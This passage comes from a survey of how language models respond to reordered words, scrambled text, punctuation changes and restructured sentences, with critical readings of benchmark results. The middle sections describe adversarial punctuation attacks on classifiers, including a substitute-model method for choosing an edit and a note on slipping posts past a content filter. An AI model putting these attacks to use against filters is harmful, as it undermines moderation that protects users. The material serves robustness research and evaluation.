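| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

GPT-3.5-turbo had a net loss of 34 problems, but its results changed on 70. To find candidates for rewriting, the researchers tried one order after another until a model failed, so a randomly chosen order would probably cause smaller drops.

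Some of the rewritten problems are also harder for people to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, uses half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes everything into $5 bills. The text mentions only afterward that he lost 10 bills while getting home. The intended reading is that he lost ten $20 bills at the start, which gives 240 bills at the end. All four models got this version wrong, and one subtracted ten $5 bills at the end and answered 290. That answer is wrong because the word "remaining" hints at an earlier loss, but a hurried reader could easily make the same mistake. *DIMSUM* (2025) raises the related problem that reordering premises can change what a pronoun refers to.

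Later studies confirm that order matters, but they don't show that one order is always best. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a general premise, such as "Birds fly", with a specific one, such as "Tweety is a bird". On one type of argument, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%, while GPT-4 Turbo's score fell. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit fallacies that people also commit. People show a similar order effect, so it is not unique to models.

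The most recent figures come from *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on logic problems whose answers could be "true", "false" or "unknown". It measured how often a model's answer changed after an edit that should make no logical difference. Reordering the premises changed 14.8% of answers on average, ranging from 8.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 20% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for DeepSeek Reasoner. With 200 problems per edit, each model's figure is uncertain by about 4 to 6 percentage points.

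Word order may not be the main cause of these changes. Repeating one of the premises, without moving any of them, changed 15.9% of answers, and adding an irrelevant premise changed 14.8%. On problems this hard (GPT-5.2 got 73% of the originals right), a model may be unsure enough that almost any edit changes some answers. Knowing how often the answers change when the identical question is asked twice would help to separate the effect of word order from this uncertainty. The figures count every change, including those from wrong to right, so they can't be compared with the accuracy drops that Chen and colleagues found.

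### Swaps that change the meaning

So far, a changed answer has counted as an error, but a model may need to change its answer when swapping words changes the meaning. The PAWS dataset tests this with pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The model has to decide whether the two sentences are paraphrases.

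Zhang and colleagues created PAWS because existing data did little to teach models about word order. In a collection of 400,000 pairs of Quora questions, only about 1,000 pairs had exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. To produce harder pairs, a program swapped words or phrases of the same grammatical category within a sentence, using a language model to keep the result fluent. Five people rated each pair. The swap had changed the meaning in 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs. Such swaps are therefore a poor way to edit a sentence without changing its meaning, even if the result reads well.

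The researchers trained six models on the ordinary Quora pairs and tested them on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. They then trained the models again with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS | PAWS, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 66.5% |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
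| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, only slightly below BERT's 33.5%. BERT had evidently learned to assume that sentences with the same words have the same meaning, the same shortcut that HANS exposes in natural language inference.

In the last column, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, more than four of the six retrained models achieved. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so its jump from 33.3% to 67.4% can't come from learning to read order. It may have learned that pairs with matching words are usually not paraphrases in this dataset. On the Wikipedia pairs, where the two answers are closer to balanced, it scored 57.1%, against about 56% for always answering "not a paraphrase". When the researchers gave it word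 representations from an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, its score rose to 68.6%. BERT scored 90.4%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar divide in natural language inference. Their passives with reversed roles were often absurd, so they also made a more plausible test by swapping people's names. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name", which contradicts the evidence that supported the original. Before training on such examples, none of the three models got more than 5% right. Afterward, ESIM got 62% right and the transformer 75%, but Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, got only 14%. The test has just 69 items, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap between Decomposable Attention and the other two models is large.

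### Scrambled text

Sinha and colleagues (2021) and Pham and colleagues (2021) reported that models often keep their answer when the words are in random order. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) says that in Pham and colleagues' study, classifiers built on BERT still did fairly well on shuffled inputs from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, mainly because single words were enough to indicate the answer. A film review containing "dreadful" is probably negative wherever the word appears, and two sentences that share many words are more likely to agree.

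Talman and colleagues deleted words instead of moving them. A BERT model trained on ordinary inference data from MNLI scored 83.7% on intact test sentences, 69.8% with every noun removed, and 52.9% with only the nouns and verbs left. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Many of the altered sentences make no sense to a person. The model was probably relying on clues left in the data, such as negations that tend to go with contradictions.

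How well a model's accuracy holds up on broken text thus depends partly on the test. When Talman and colleagues deleted the nouns from the first part of ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool a model, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7%. That loss was twice as large as BERT's on MNLI. The two results come from different models, so the choice of dataset may not explain the whole difference.

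The effect of reordering also depends on the task. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual models on filling in missing words. Full scrambling brought their accuracy close to zero in every language, including Russian, where case endings survive the scrambling. A sentiment classifier can often rely on one strong word, but predicting a missing word usually depends on how the words around it relate to each other.

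Large language models can also extract much from disordered text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models a written chain of reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the final answer. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the chain were shuffled, but below 3% when each word was replaced by one drawn at random according to the original word frequencies. Shuffling *tokens*, the fragments of words and numbers that a model processes, reduced accuracy to 1.3% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A chain with its words shuffled probably still contains the final answer as an intact number, perhaps several times, so the models may have found it without following any of the reasoning.

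Finding the meaning of scrambled text is different from restoring its order. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces OrderProbe, a benchmark that tests restoration with 3,543 four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one conventional order, whereas a scrambled sentence can often be repaired in several acceptable ways. The benchmark includes all 23 wrong orders of each expression.

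Without step-by-step reasoning, the best of twelve models restored 31% of the expressions. With it, most models improved, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. The model scores without step-by-step reasoning may be too low. According to the main text, the models had to give both the restored expression and its meaning, but the basic prompt in the appendix asks only for the meaning.

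The models often explained an expression correctly without restoring its original order. Kang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese idiom for a woman of extraordinary beauty, made of the characters for "topple", "state", "topple" and "city". Given the scrambled characters, DeepSeek-V3 explained the idiom correctly, while Qwen-3-8B described the fall of a country and its cities. A model can recall a familiar idiom from its characters alone, so a correct explanation doesn't show that it has worked out their order.

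A more basic problem with scrambled inputs as a test is that nobody can say what the right output is. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) found that translation systems tended to translate disordered sentences as if the words were in their normal order. This is useful if the disorder was an accident, but a system that restores the expected order might also translate "man bites dog" as "dog bites man".

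### Why stability is not enough

Reordering can't fool a model that ignores word order. If a model f satisfies f(σ(x)) = f(x) for every text x and every reordering σ of its words, its worst-case accuracy under reordering equals its ordinary accuracy. Some of the certified defences in a later section use this property.

The same property means that if x and σ(x) have different correct answers, f must be wrong on at least one of them. Its accuracy over a set of such pairs therefore can't exceed 50%, however much training data it has.

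Among the three models that Kim and colleagues tested, Decomposable Attention lost the least accuracy on faithful passives, so a test made only of harmless edits would have ranked it as the most robust, but it got almost none of the reversed passives right. After training on both kinds of passive, ESIM and the transformer scored at least 98% on the reversed ones and about 87% and 89% on the faithful ones. Decomposable Attention reached only 50.4% on the reversed passives, no better than guessing between the two labels, and its score on the faithful ones fell from 83.0% to 73.3%. It could not distinguish "A large umbrella is being used by a woman" from "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", so learning to reject the second sentence meant rejecting the first as well.

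An unchanged answer after a harmless reordering may therefore mean only that the model didn't use word order. A test can rule this out by pairing each sentence with two variants, a harmless reordering and a swap that changes the correct answer, and giving credit only when the model gets all three right. A model that ignores order scores zero, as does one that changes its answer whenever the order changes, like the RoBERTa model in the earlier section that usually judged active and passive questions by which name came first.

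A model that handles both kinds of edit has to register the order and then work out whether it matters. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, offers some evidence that better models do register it. The problems list rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among irrelevant ones and ask for G(F(3)). Tao gave 16 small models 100 problems in each of three settings, with every problem in the same 50 orders, and recorded the models' internal representations. For each model, Tao then calculated a ratio:

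SNR = (variation between the averages for different orders) / (variation between problems in the same order)

A model that ignored the order of the rules would have a ratio near zero. The more accurate models tended to have higher ratios, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in the three settings. The 0.62 correlation, from the problems with the longest chains of rules, was no longer statistically significant once Tao controlled for model size. The correlations don't show that representing the order helps a model solve the problem, since the ratio may partly reflect superficial traces of position. But they count against the idea that a model must erase differences between orderings to answer consistently, and against using the similarity of internal representations as a measure of robustness.

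## How much does changing the punctuation change a model's answers?

For BERT and later models, punctuation edits between words usually lower accuracy by a few points, unless an attacker tries hundreds of edits and keeps the most damaging one. Edits inside words lower it far more, but they are more like spelling mistakes than changes of grammar. The largest reported effects for language models, up to 46 points, come from changing the mark that separates the worked examples in a prompt, which isn't an edit to a sentence.

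### Between words and inside words

The comma in "On Monday, the committee rejected the proposal" falls between two words, so every word keeps its normal spelling. A punctuation mark can also be inserted inside a word, as in "The movie is withou't intent". A common word such as "without" usually has its own token, but the apostrophe makes the *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, split it into pieces, perhaps "with", "ou", an apostrophe and "t". The model then receives fragments that rarely occur together, even though a reader sees only a typing error.

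*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes an extreme case with a letter instead of punctuation. Inserting the letter "A" among the characters of a text reduced a model's accuracy to 3.2% in one setting, apparently because the tokenizer often merged the "A" with its neighbours. The anomaly disappeared when researchers forced the tokenizer to treat every character separately.

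A punctuation mark between words leaves the words' tokens unchanged, but it can change the meaning of the sentence. In "The committee rejected the proposals which arrived late", the relative clause restricts the noun, so the sentence concerns only the late proposals. With a comma after "proposals", the sentence means that the committee rejected all the proposals and that all of them were late. Only the version with the comma entails "The committee rejected all the proposals", so adding the comma changes the correct label in an inference test.

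The comma after "On Monday" does not change the sentence's meaning. A program that inserts commas at random will make some edits that change the meaning and some that don't, so someone has to check each one.

### One edit chosen from hundreds

Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Punctuation-level Attack*, tested how much damage a single punctuation mark can do. They illustrated their four edits with a sentence that includes the words "consider, even though the courts didn't actually find, Klaus guilty of murder". A classifier that judges whether sentences are acceptable English rated the original acceptable with 99.7% confidence, but changed its answer after each edit.

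| Edit | Change to the sentence | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | a comma after "guilty" | unacceptable, 96.6% |
| Move | the comma after "consider" goes one word earlier | unacceptable, 93.0% |
| Delete | the comma after "consider" | unacceptable, 84.4% |
| Replace | the comma after "find" becomes a full-width comma, as used in Chinese | unacceptable, 98.8% |

The number of possible edits varies greatly with the type of edit. With k marks to choose from and n tokens in the text, there are k·n ways to insert one mark. If the text already has t marks, there are n·t ways to move one, k·t ways to replace one and only t ways to delete one. Wang and colleagues report average numbers of candidates that imply k was about 36. "On Monday the committee rejected the proposal" has seven words, so there are about 7 × 36 = 252 ways to insert one mark. Their formula for two insertions, k²·n·(n + 1),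 gives over 72,000.

Trying every candidate on the victim model would take many queries. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose one edit in advance, using only the victim's top answers:

1. Have the victim label a set of training texts, and train a *substitute* model to give the same labels.
2. Use the substitute to turn the text under attack into a vector, E(text).
3. Estimate the vector of each edited text by addition instead of running the substitute on it. For an insertion, E(x′) = E(text) + E(position) + E(mark).
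4. Score the candidates with another classifier, trained on earlier edits and whether they worked, and submit the one with the highest score.

They call this a zero-query attack, but only the text under attack needs no queries. The first step still requires the victim model's labels for a whole set of training texts, so someone trying to get past a content filter would have to submit many posts before the one they want to get through.

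The experiments tested the attack on two models for each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA), judging whether two Quora questions mean the same thing (QQP), and natural language inference (WANLI). The table gives the *fooling rate*, the share of texts on which the attack changed the model's answer.

| Task and model | Insert, one guess | Insert, all candidates | Move, all | Replace, all | Delete, all |
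|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, ELECTRA | 67.4% | 90.8% | 80.4% | 74.6% | 5.9% |
| CoLA, XLM-R | 28.8% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 20.2% | 5.9% |
| QQP, DistilBERT (first version) | 14.7% | 47.2% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 6.0% |
| QQP, DistilBERT (second version) | 8.7% | 48.2% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 7.0% |
| WANLI, RoBERTa | 8.4% | 66.7% | 26.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% |
| WANLI, DeBERTa | 15.3% | 80.1% | 38.4% | 54.8% | 9.0% |

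The rates for "all candidates" are worst cases over many attempts, averaging 363 insertions per text on CoLA, 958 on QQP and 1,161 on WANLI. If the attempts were independent, a chance of about one in 700 per insertion would be enough to fool DeBERTa on 80% of texts. They aren't independent, so the true chance is probably higher. The "one guess" column is closer to what a single edit can do, and its rates outside CoLA are between 8% and 15%. That edit is the one the search rated most harmful, so a randomly placed mark would probably fool the models less often.

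A simpler possible explanation for the high rates on CoLA is that many of the edits change the right answer. The task is to judge whether a sentence is correct English, and "guilty, of murder" has a misplaced comma. If that comma makes the sentence unacceptable, the classifier's new answer is right, and the edited text isn't an adversarial example. CoLA's labels mainly concern grammar, so punctuation arguably shouldn't count, but people would need to confirm that the edits leave the right answer unchanged.

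On the other two tasks, a stray comma usually doesn't change the correct answer. But a search through a thousand candidates will also find the few edits that change the meaning, and a question mark in the middle of a premise could easily do so. Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether the original labels were still correct after the successful edits. Some of their edits, such as replacing a comma with its full-width version, change the character code but not the punctuation, much like the look-alike letters used against detectors of AI-written text.

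The same doubt applies to their experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Given the prompt "a professional photograph of an astronaut riding a triceratops", it drew both the astronaut and the triceratops. When the researchers added a full stop after "astronaut", the triceratops disappeared. A person might also take the full stop as the end of the description.

### Does an inserted mark work by shifting the other tokens?

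Wang and colleagues explain the attack by position. They model part of the network as a weighted sum in which each position i has its own weight wᵢ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Replacing a word changes one term. Inserting a mark p at position i moves every later token one place along, so that each meets a different weight:

w₁x₁ + … + wᵢp + wᵢ₊₁xᵢ + … + wₙ₊₁xₙ

Inserting a comma at position i in a sentence of n words changes n − i + 2 terms. In "On Monday the committee rejected the proposal", a comma at position 3 would change six terms, one for the comma and one for each of the five words after it.

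The attacked models don't work like this sum. A transformer applies the same weights at every position and adds information about each token's position. DeBERTa mainly uses the distances between tokens, which stay the same for any two tokens on the same side of the inserted mark. If shifting the tokens were the main cause, DeBERTa should have resisted insertions better than RoBERTa, but the attack fooled it more often.

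The success rates don't fit the explanation well either. Replacing one mark with another shifts no tokens, yet on WANLI it fooled both models more often than moving a mark did, although there were about twice as many candidate replacements as moves. Insertions shift the most tokens in the first third of a sentence, but they succeeded least often there and most often in the middle.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an attacker who keeps inserting punctuation marks must eventually succeed. If each of M candidate edits fails independently with probability at most p, where p < 1, the chance that all fail is at most pᴹ, which approaches zero as M grows. But this assumes that every edit has some chance of working. A model that discards punctuation gives the same answer every time, so its p is 1.

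### Commas that matter and commas that don't

Ek, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *How does Punctuation Affect Neural Models in Natural Language Inference*, made a much larger edit without searching for changes that would cause errors. They made two versions of the inference dataset MNLI, one with a full stop at the end of every sentence and one with all punctuation removed. They trained three models on each version and tested them on both. Two were LSTMs, the simple BiLSTM and the three-layer HBMP.

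| Model | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 72.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 42.4% |
| HBMP | 72.8% | 43.0% | 72.9% | 43.6% |
| BERT | 83.5% | 81.6% | 81.9% | 83.0% |

The LSTMs lost about 30 points whenever the punctuation in the test differed from that in training, which left them about 10 points above guessing. BERT lost 1.9 points when only the training data had punctuation, and gained 1.1 when only the test data did. Removing every mark shifts the position of most tokens in a longer sentence, so BERT's small loss is further evidence that shifting alone doesn't explain why single insertions succeed.

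Ek and colleagues suggest that BERT's attention mechanism learns to ignore irrelevant tokens more easily than an LSTM does. They point out that HBMP also started from pretrained word vectors, so pretraining can't fully explain the difference. But those vectors give each word one fixed representation, while BERT's pretraining adjusts the entire network on running text with varied punctuation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. Some of the drop in performance may also come from damaged words, because removing every non-alphanumeric character takes the apostrophe out of "don't".

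A model's answers can be stable because it ignores punctuation, just as a model can withstand reordering by ignoring word order. To test this, Ek and colleagues wrote 18 sentence pairs in which the label depends on the punctuation. For example, "God is good" follows from "No, god is good" but contradicts "No god is good". The HBMP and BERT models scored between 44% and 61%. BERT, whether trained with or without punctuation, answered that "There is no good god" follows from both "No, god is good" and "No god is good", though it contradicts the first.

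Eighteen pairs are too few to rank the models, and some of the labels are debatable. The researchers count four people in "my mother, Anna, Smith and John", but if Anna is the mother's name there are three. They also label "I hear John speaking" as contradicting "I hear 'John says come here'", but "neither" seems a better answer because John might be the one who says those words. One of the HBMP models gave that answer and was marked wrong.

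Even so, it would be surprising if BERT had learned these distinctions from MNLI. Ek and colleagues looked through the data and found that punctuation rarely affected the label, so a model trained on it would gain little from using commas. Commas are more useful to parsers because they often help show where a phrase ends.

### Stray marks in maths problems

In *ArithmAttack*, Abedin, Qamar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of sentence punctuation on large language models. They inserted full stops, commas, exclamation marks, question marks, semicolons and colons at random places between the words of maths problems, adding marks equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the number of words. They tested eight models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and prompted them to reason step by step.

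On the benchmark GSM8K, the results (accuracy in %) for four of them were:

| Model | Original | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 73.8 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.1 | 56.0 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.7 | 45.1 | 36.5 | 35.6 |

The average drop across all eight models was 2.6 points with one mark for every ten words, 5.8 points at the middle level and 8.3 points with one mark for every two words. Only the lowest level resembles what a careless writer might produce. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, had some of the largest drops.

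Abedin and colleagues conclude that the punctuation marks did more harm on GSM8K than on MultiArith, a set of 180 easier problems. This is true of the share of correct answers that became wrong, but not of the drop in accuracy. At the highest level, the eight models lost an average of 12.4 points on MultiArith, and Llama 3.1 fell from 99.4% to 83.9%. A model that starts near 100% has hardly any wrong answers that could become right and offset the losses.

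On GSM8K that offset was large. Averaged over the three levels, 12.5% of Llama 3.1's correct answers became wrong, which is about 10% of all problems. Its accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, so around 7% of problems must have gone from wrong to right. Extra punctuation is unlikely to make a problem easier, so many of the changes in both directions probably happened because the model was unsure of its answers.

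The evidence that the edits preserved the meaning is weak. The edited problems all scored 100% for similarity on the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model, which suggests that the encoder discards punctuation. If so, it would also give a perfect score to an edit that reversed the meaning by moving a comma. The edits kept all the words and numbers, though, so most of the problems probably still had the same answers.

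### Marks inside words

*Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) describes a score-based attack that inserts punctuation marks inside words. The attack first deletes each word in turn to find which ones the model's confidence depends on most. Starting with the most important word, it tries each permitted mark at each position inside the word and keeps the version that lowers the confidence most, then moves to the next word until the answer changes.

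Using only hyphens and apostrophes, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4%, so it succeeded on about 79% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly. It took an average of 75 queries and altered 18% of the words, or three to four words in a typical review. BERT classified one review ending "the movie is without intent" as negative, but switched to positive after a single change, from "without" to "withou't".

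Two people judged 100 of the altered reviews, chose the correct sentiment 98% of the time and rated every review as similar to the original. In a separate test, two readers read lists of words aloud at 87 words a minute when the words were intact, 63 when most of the words contained stray apostrophes, 32 with mixed symbols and 7 with random letters. The altered reviews are therefore valid adversarial examples by the definition used here, but they aren't syntactic alterations, because the spelling changes and the grammar doesn't.

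Inserting a letter into a word lowers accuracy nearly as much as inserting a punctuation mark, which is further evidence for treating these edits as misspellings. Formento and colleagues compared each mark with the letters "a" to "m", inserted in the same way. A full stop lowered BERT's accuracy by 5 to 8 points more than a letter did, and an apostrophe by 2 to 5 points more. The hyphen's effect ranged from slightly smaller than a letter's to 3 points larger. These differences are small compared with the drop of more than 60 points, so most of the damage comes from breaking up the word, whichever character is used.

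The most effective defence was to remove all punctuation before the model reads the text, which turns "withou't" back into "without". This lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 2.6 points. When the researchers also trained the model further on text without punctuation, its accuracy was 0.6 points lower than that of a model given the same amount of further training on normal text. The defence stops every punctuation edit, but it also makes "No, god is good" identical to "No god is good". Film reviews seldom depend on such differences.

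Milder versions of this defence can still be attacked. Removing only the marks inside words lowered performance by 1.2 points, and an attacker can get around it by adding a space next to the mark. Exempting hyphens and apostrophes, so that "don't" stays intact, did not lower performance, but it left the attacker the two marks that had already brought BERT down to 17.4%.

Formento and colleagues also used a grammar checker to reject faulty texts before they reached the model. With this filter, accuracy on film reviews was between 66% and 80% after attacks that used a single type of punctuation mark. The protection varied widely between datasets and models, and the filter would also reject some texts by honest writers who make careless mistakes.

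*Adversarial training*, which adds successful attacks to the training data, helped much less. Adding 20% more data of this kind raised accuracy after attack from 29.4% to 36.8% for hyphens and from 17.0% to 23.4% for apostrophes. Accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed.

### The mark between two examples

Many benchmark prompts begin with a few solved questions that show the model what an answer should look like. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these questions. They tried 30 characters, including the newline, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives the gap, in points, between the best and worst characters on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

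| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Qwen's score hardly changed on ARC-Challenge but varied by 23.5 points on MMLU. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to punctuation, since the larger Llama model had the largest gap of all on CommonsenseQA.

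The gap between the best and worst of 30 characters overstates the effect of a typical change. A fairer comparison is between the newline, an ordinary way to separate examples, and the average of all 30 characters. The losses on MMLU are still large, even though every question and answer stays the same. The average was lower than the newline's score by 12.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7 for Gemma, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.7 for Qwen.

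For GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, Su and colleagues report an even wider gap in MMLU accuracy, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Most of the gap comes from two characters, the question mark and the colon (48.9%). Every other character gave at least 61%. The scoring may also have contributed. For the open models, the researchers could compare the probabilities of the possible answers, but for GPT-4o they had to extract a letter from the written reply. The standard extraction rule had failed on GPT-4o's replies, so they wrote their own. A correct answer in an unexpected form would have counted as wrong.

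Much of the loss seems to come from models failing to identify where one example ends and the next begins. When the prompt stated which character separated the examples, average accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 29.9% to 57.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52.2% to 77.8% for the 70B model. On MMLU, Qwen gained 14.2 points. In a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a key in a list, Su and colleagues also found that newlines directed 25% more attention to the right key than spaces did.

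Their training experiment complicates the claim that this weakness is everywhere. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, once with normal formatting and once with random separators, and report that the random separators didn't help. But after normal fine-tuning, its MMLU scores across the 30 characters ranged only from 57.0% to 58.1%, which left hardly any sensitivity to reduce. They give no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so it's impossible to tell whether normal fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or the model never had it.

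*PROMPTPRISM* (Jeoung, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It found no statistically significant effect from changing the separator between the parts of a prompt, such as the instruction, the examples and the question. Some scores still fell considerably. Replacing a blank line with a tab lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 47.2 to 33.5, a relative fall of 29%, and replacing it with a row of hash signs lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56.5 to 51.3.

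Jeoung and colleagues conclude that models are robust to such changes, but their test was too small to support this. It covered one text-generation task, with five prompts and ten items per condition, whereas MMLU has thousands of questions. With so few items, a real difference of several points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The two studies also changed different boundaries and scored different kinds of answers, so both results could be correct.

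Replacing the line break between two exam questions with a semicolon changes the layout of the prompt. Neither study edited the punctuation of a sentence, so the results don't show how a model would respond to a missing comma in a question.

Newer models are less sensitive to at least one kind of layout change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) took prompts with no solved examples and padded the beginning and end with characters such as quotation marks, spaces and newlines. With the worst padding for each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 1.9 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 0.8 points. The open models lost between 5.4 points (Qwen 3 32B) and 21.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

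The worst of the word-level edits, which included typing errors and split or merged words, still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3.

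## How robust are today's large language models to restructured sentences?

Large language models usually lose less than 3 points of accuracy when researchers restructure a test's sentences but keep the vocabulary. The main evidence comes from Kostić and colleagues, who also found that synonyms lowered accuracy more than grammatical changes did, by a wide margin on MMLU. Part of that margin probably comes from how they made the synonym edits, and a second study didn't reproduce it. Studies that look for the most damaging of several rewordings report much larger losses, but those rewordings change words as well as grammar.

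### Eight rewrites and 23 models

Kostić and colleagues made two versions of each of three benchmarks, one by changing the grammar and one by substituting synonyms. MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. They took 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the model must find each answer in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA has 20 clinical cases with 135 open questions. Another language model marks the answers against 1,337 weighted criteria, and each case is worth up to 50 points.

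To make the grammatical version, a program splits each text into sentences, and a dependency parser finds the subject, object and other main parts of each one. The program then uses rules to check which of eight types of rewrite the sentence allows, and picks one at random if there are several. The language model Llama 3.3 70B is given the sentence, its parsed parts and the chosen type of rewrite, and writes the new sentence. The model may change only the main clause.

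The eight rewrites form four pairs that run in opposite directions:

| Rewrites | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Active to passive, and back | "The committee rejected the proposal" / "The proposal was rejected by the committee" | a subject other than "it", an object, and a verb other than "have"; for the way back, a by-phrase naming the agent |
| Extraposition, and back | "That the vote was close surprised nobody" / "It surprised nobody that the vote was close" | a clause as subject; for the way back, "it" as subject and a clause as complement |
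| Moving a question word to the front, and back | "The committee rejected which proposal?" / "Which proposal did the committee reject?" | a question word that isn't the subject |
| Dative alternation, in both directions | "The chair sent the committee a report" / "The chair sent a report to the committee" | a direct object and a recipient |

One MMLU item begins with a sentence crediting the psychologist Abraham Maslow with the idea that "some motives are more imperative to survival than others". The question that follows is "Which of the following approaches expresses this?", and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the grammatically altered version, the first sentence starts with the idea and ends with "was proposed by Abraham Maslow", and the question becomes "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" The four options stay the same.

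For the synonym version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words throughout the item. "Motives" became "motivations", "survival" became "existence", and the correct option became "Ladder of necessities".

The 23 models ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, apart from several whose makers don't publish a size. Each answered the original and both edited versions, without solved examples in the prompt and with the randomness setting at zero.

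### Average losses

The table gives the loss in points for the average model and for six of the 23. A negative number is a gain. The SQuAD figures use F1, which gives partial credit for words that an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Model | MMLU, original score | MMLU, grammar | MMLU, synonyms | SQuAD, grammar | SQuAD, synonyms | AMEGA, grammar | AMEGA, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
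| Average of 23 | 67.3 | 1.64 | 7.72 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 0.54 | 1.25 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.5 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | −0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

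A loss of 1.64 points on MMLU means about 260 fewer correct answers. MMLU has so many questions that even small differences are measurable, and the grammatical edits had a statistically significant effect on 19 of the 23 models. On AMEGA, the effect was significant for only five models, and five others scored slightly higher after the rewrite. The average AMEGA loss was 0.54, about 1% of the maximum score.

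Kostić and colleagues also compared how the models ranked before and after the edits, using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two orders. For the grammatical edits, τ was 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both SQuAD and AMEGA. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs switched order, while 0.99 means about one did. GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD even though its score fell.

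They conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. For SQuAD, a less worrying explanation for the changes in ranking is that many models were nearly tied to begin with. On a third measure of SQuAD answers, which compares their meanings, 12 of the 23 models originally scored between 92.0 and 94.4. Small losses that differ slightly between models are enough to reorder such a group, as would be a different sample of questions.

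### Do synonyms really do more damage?

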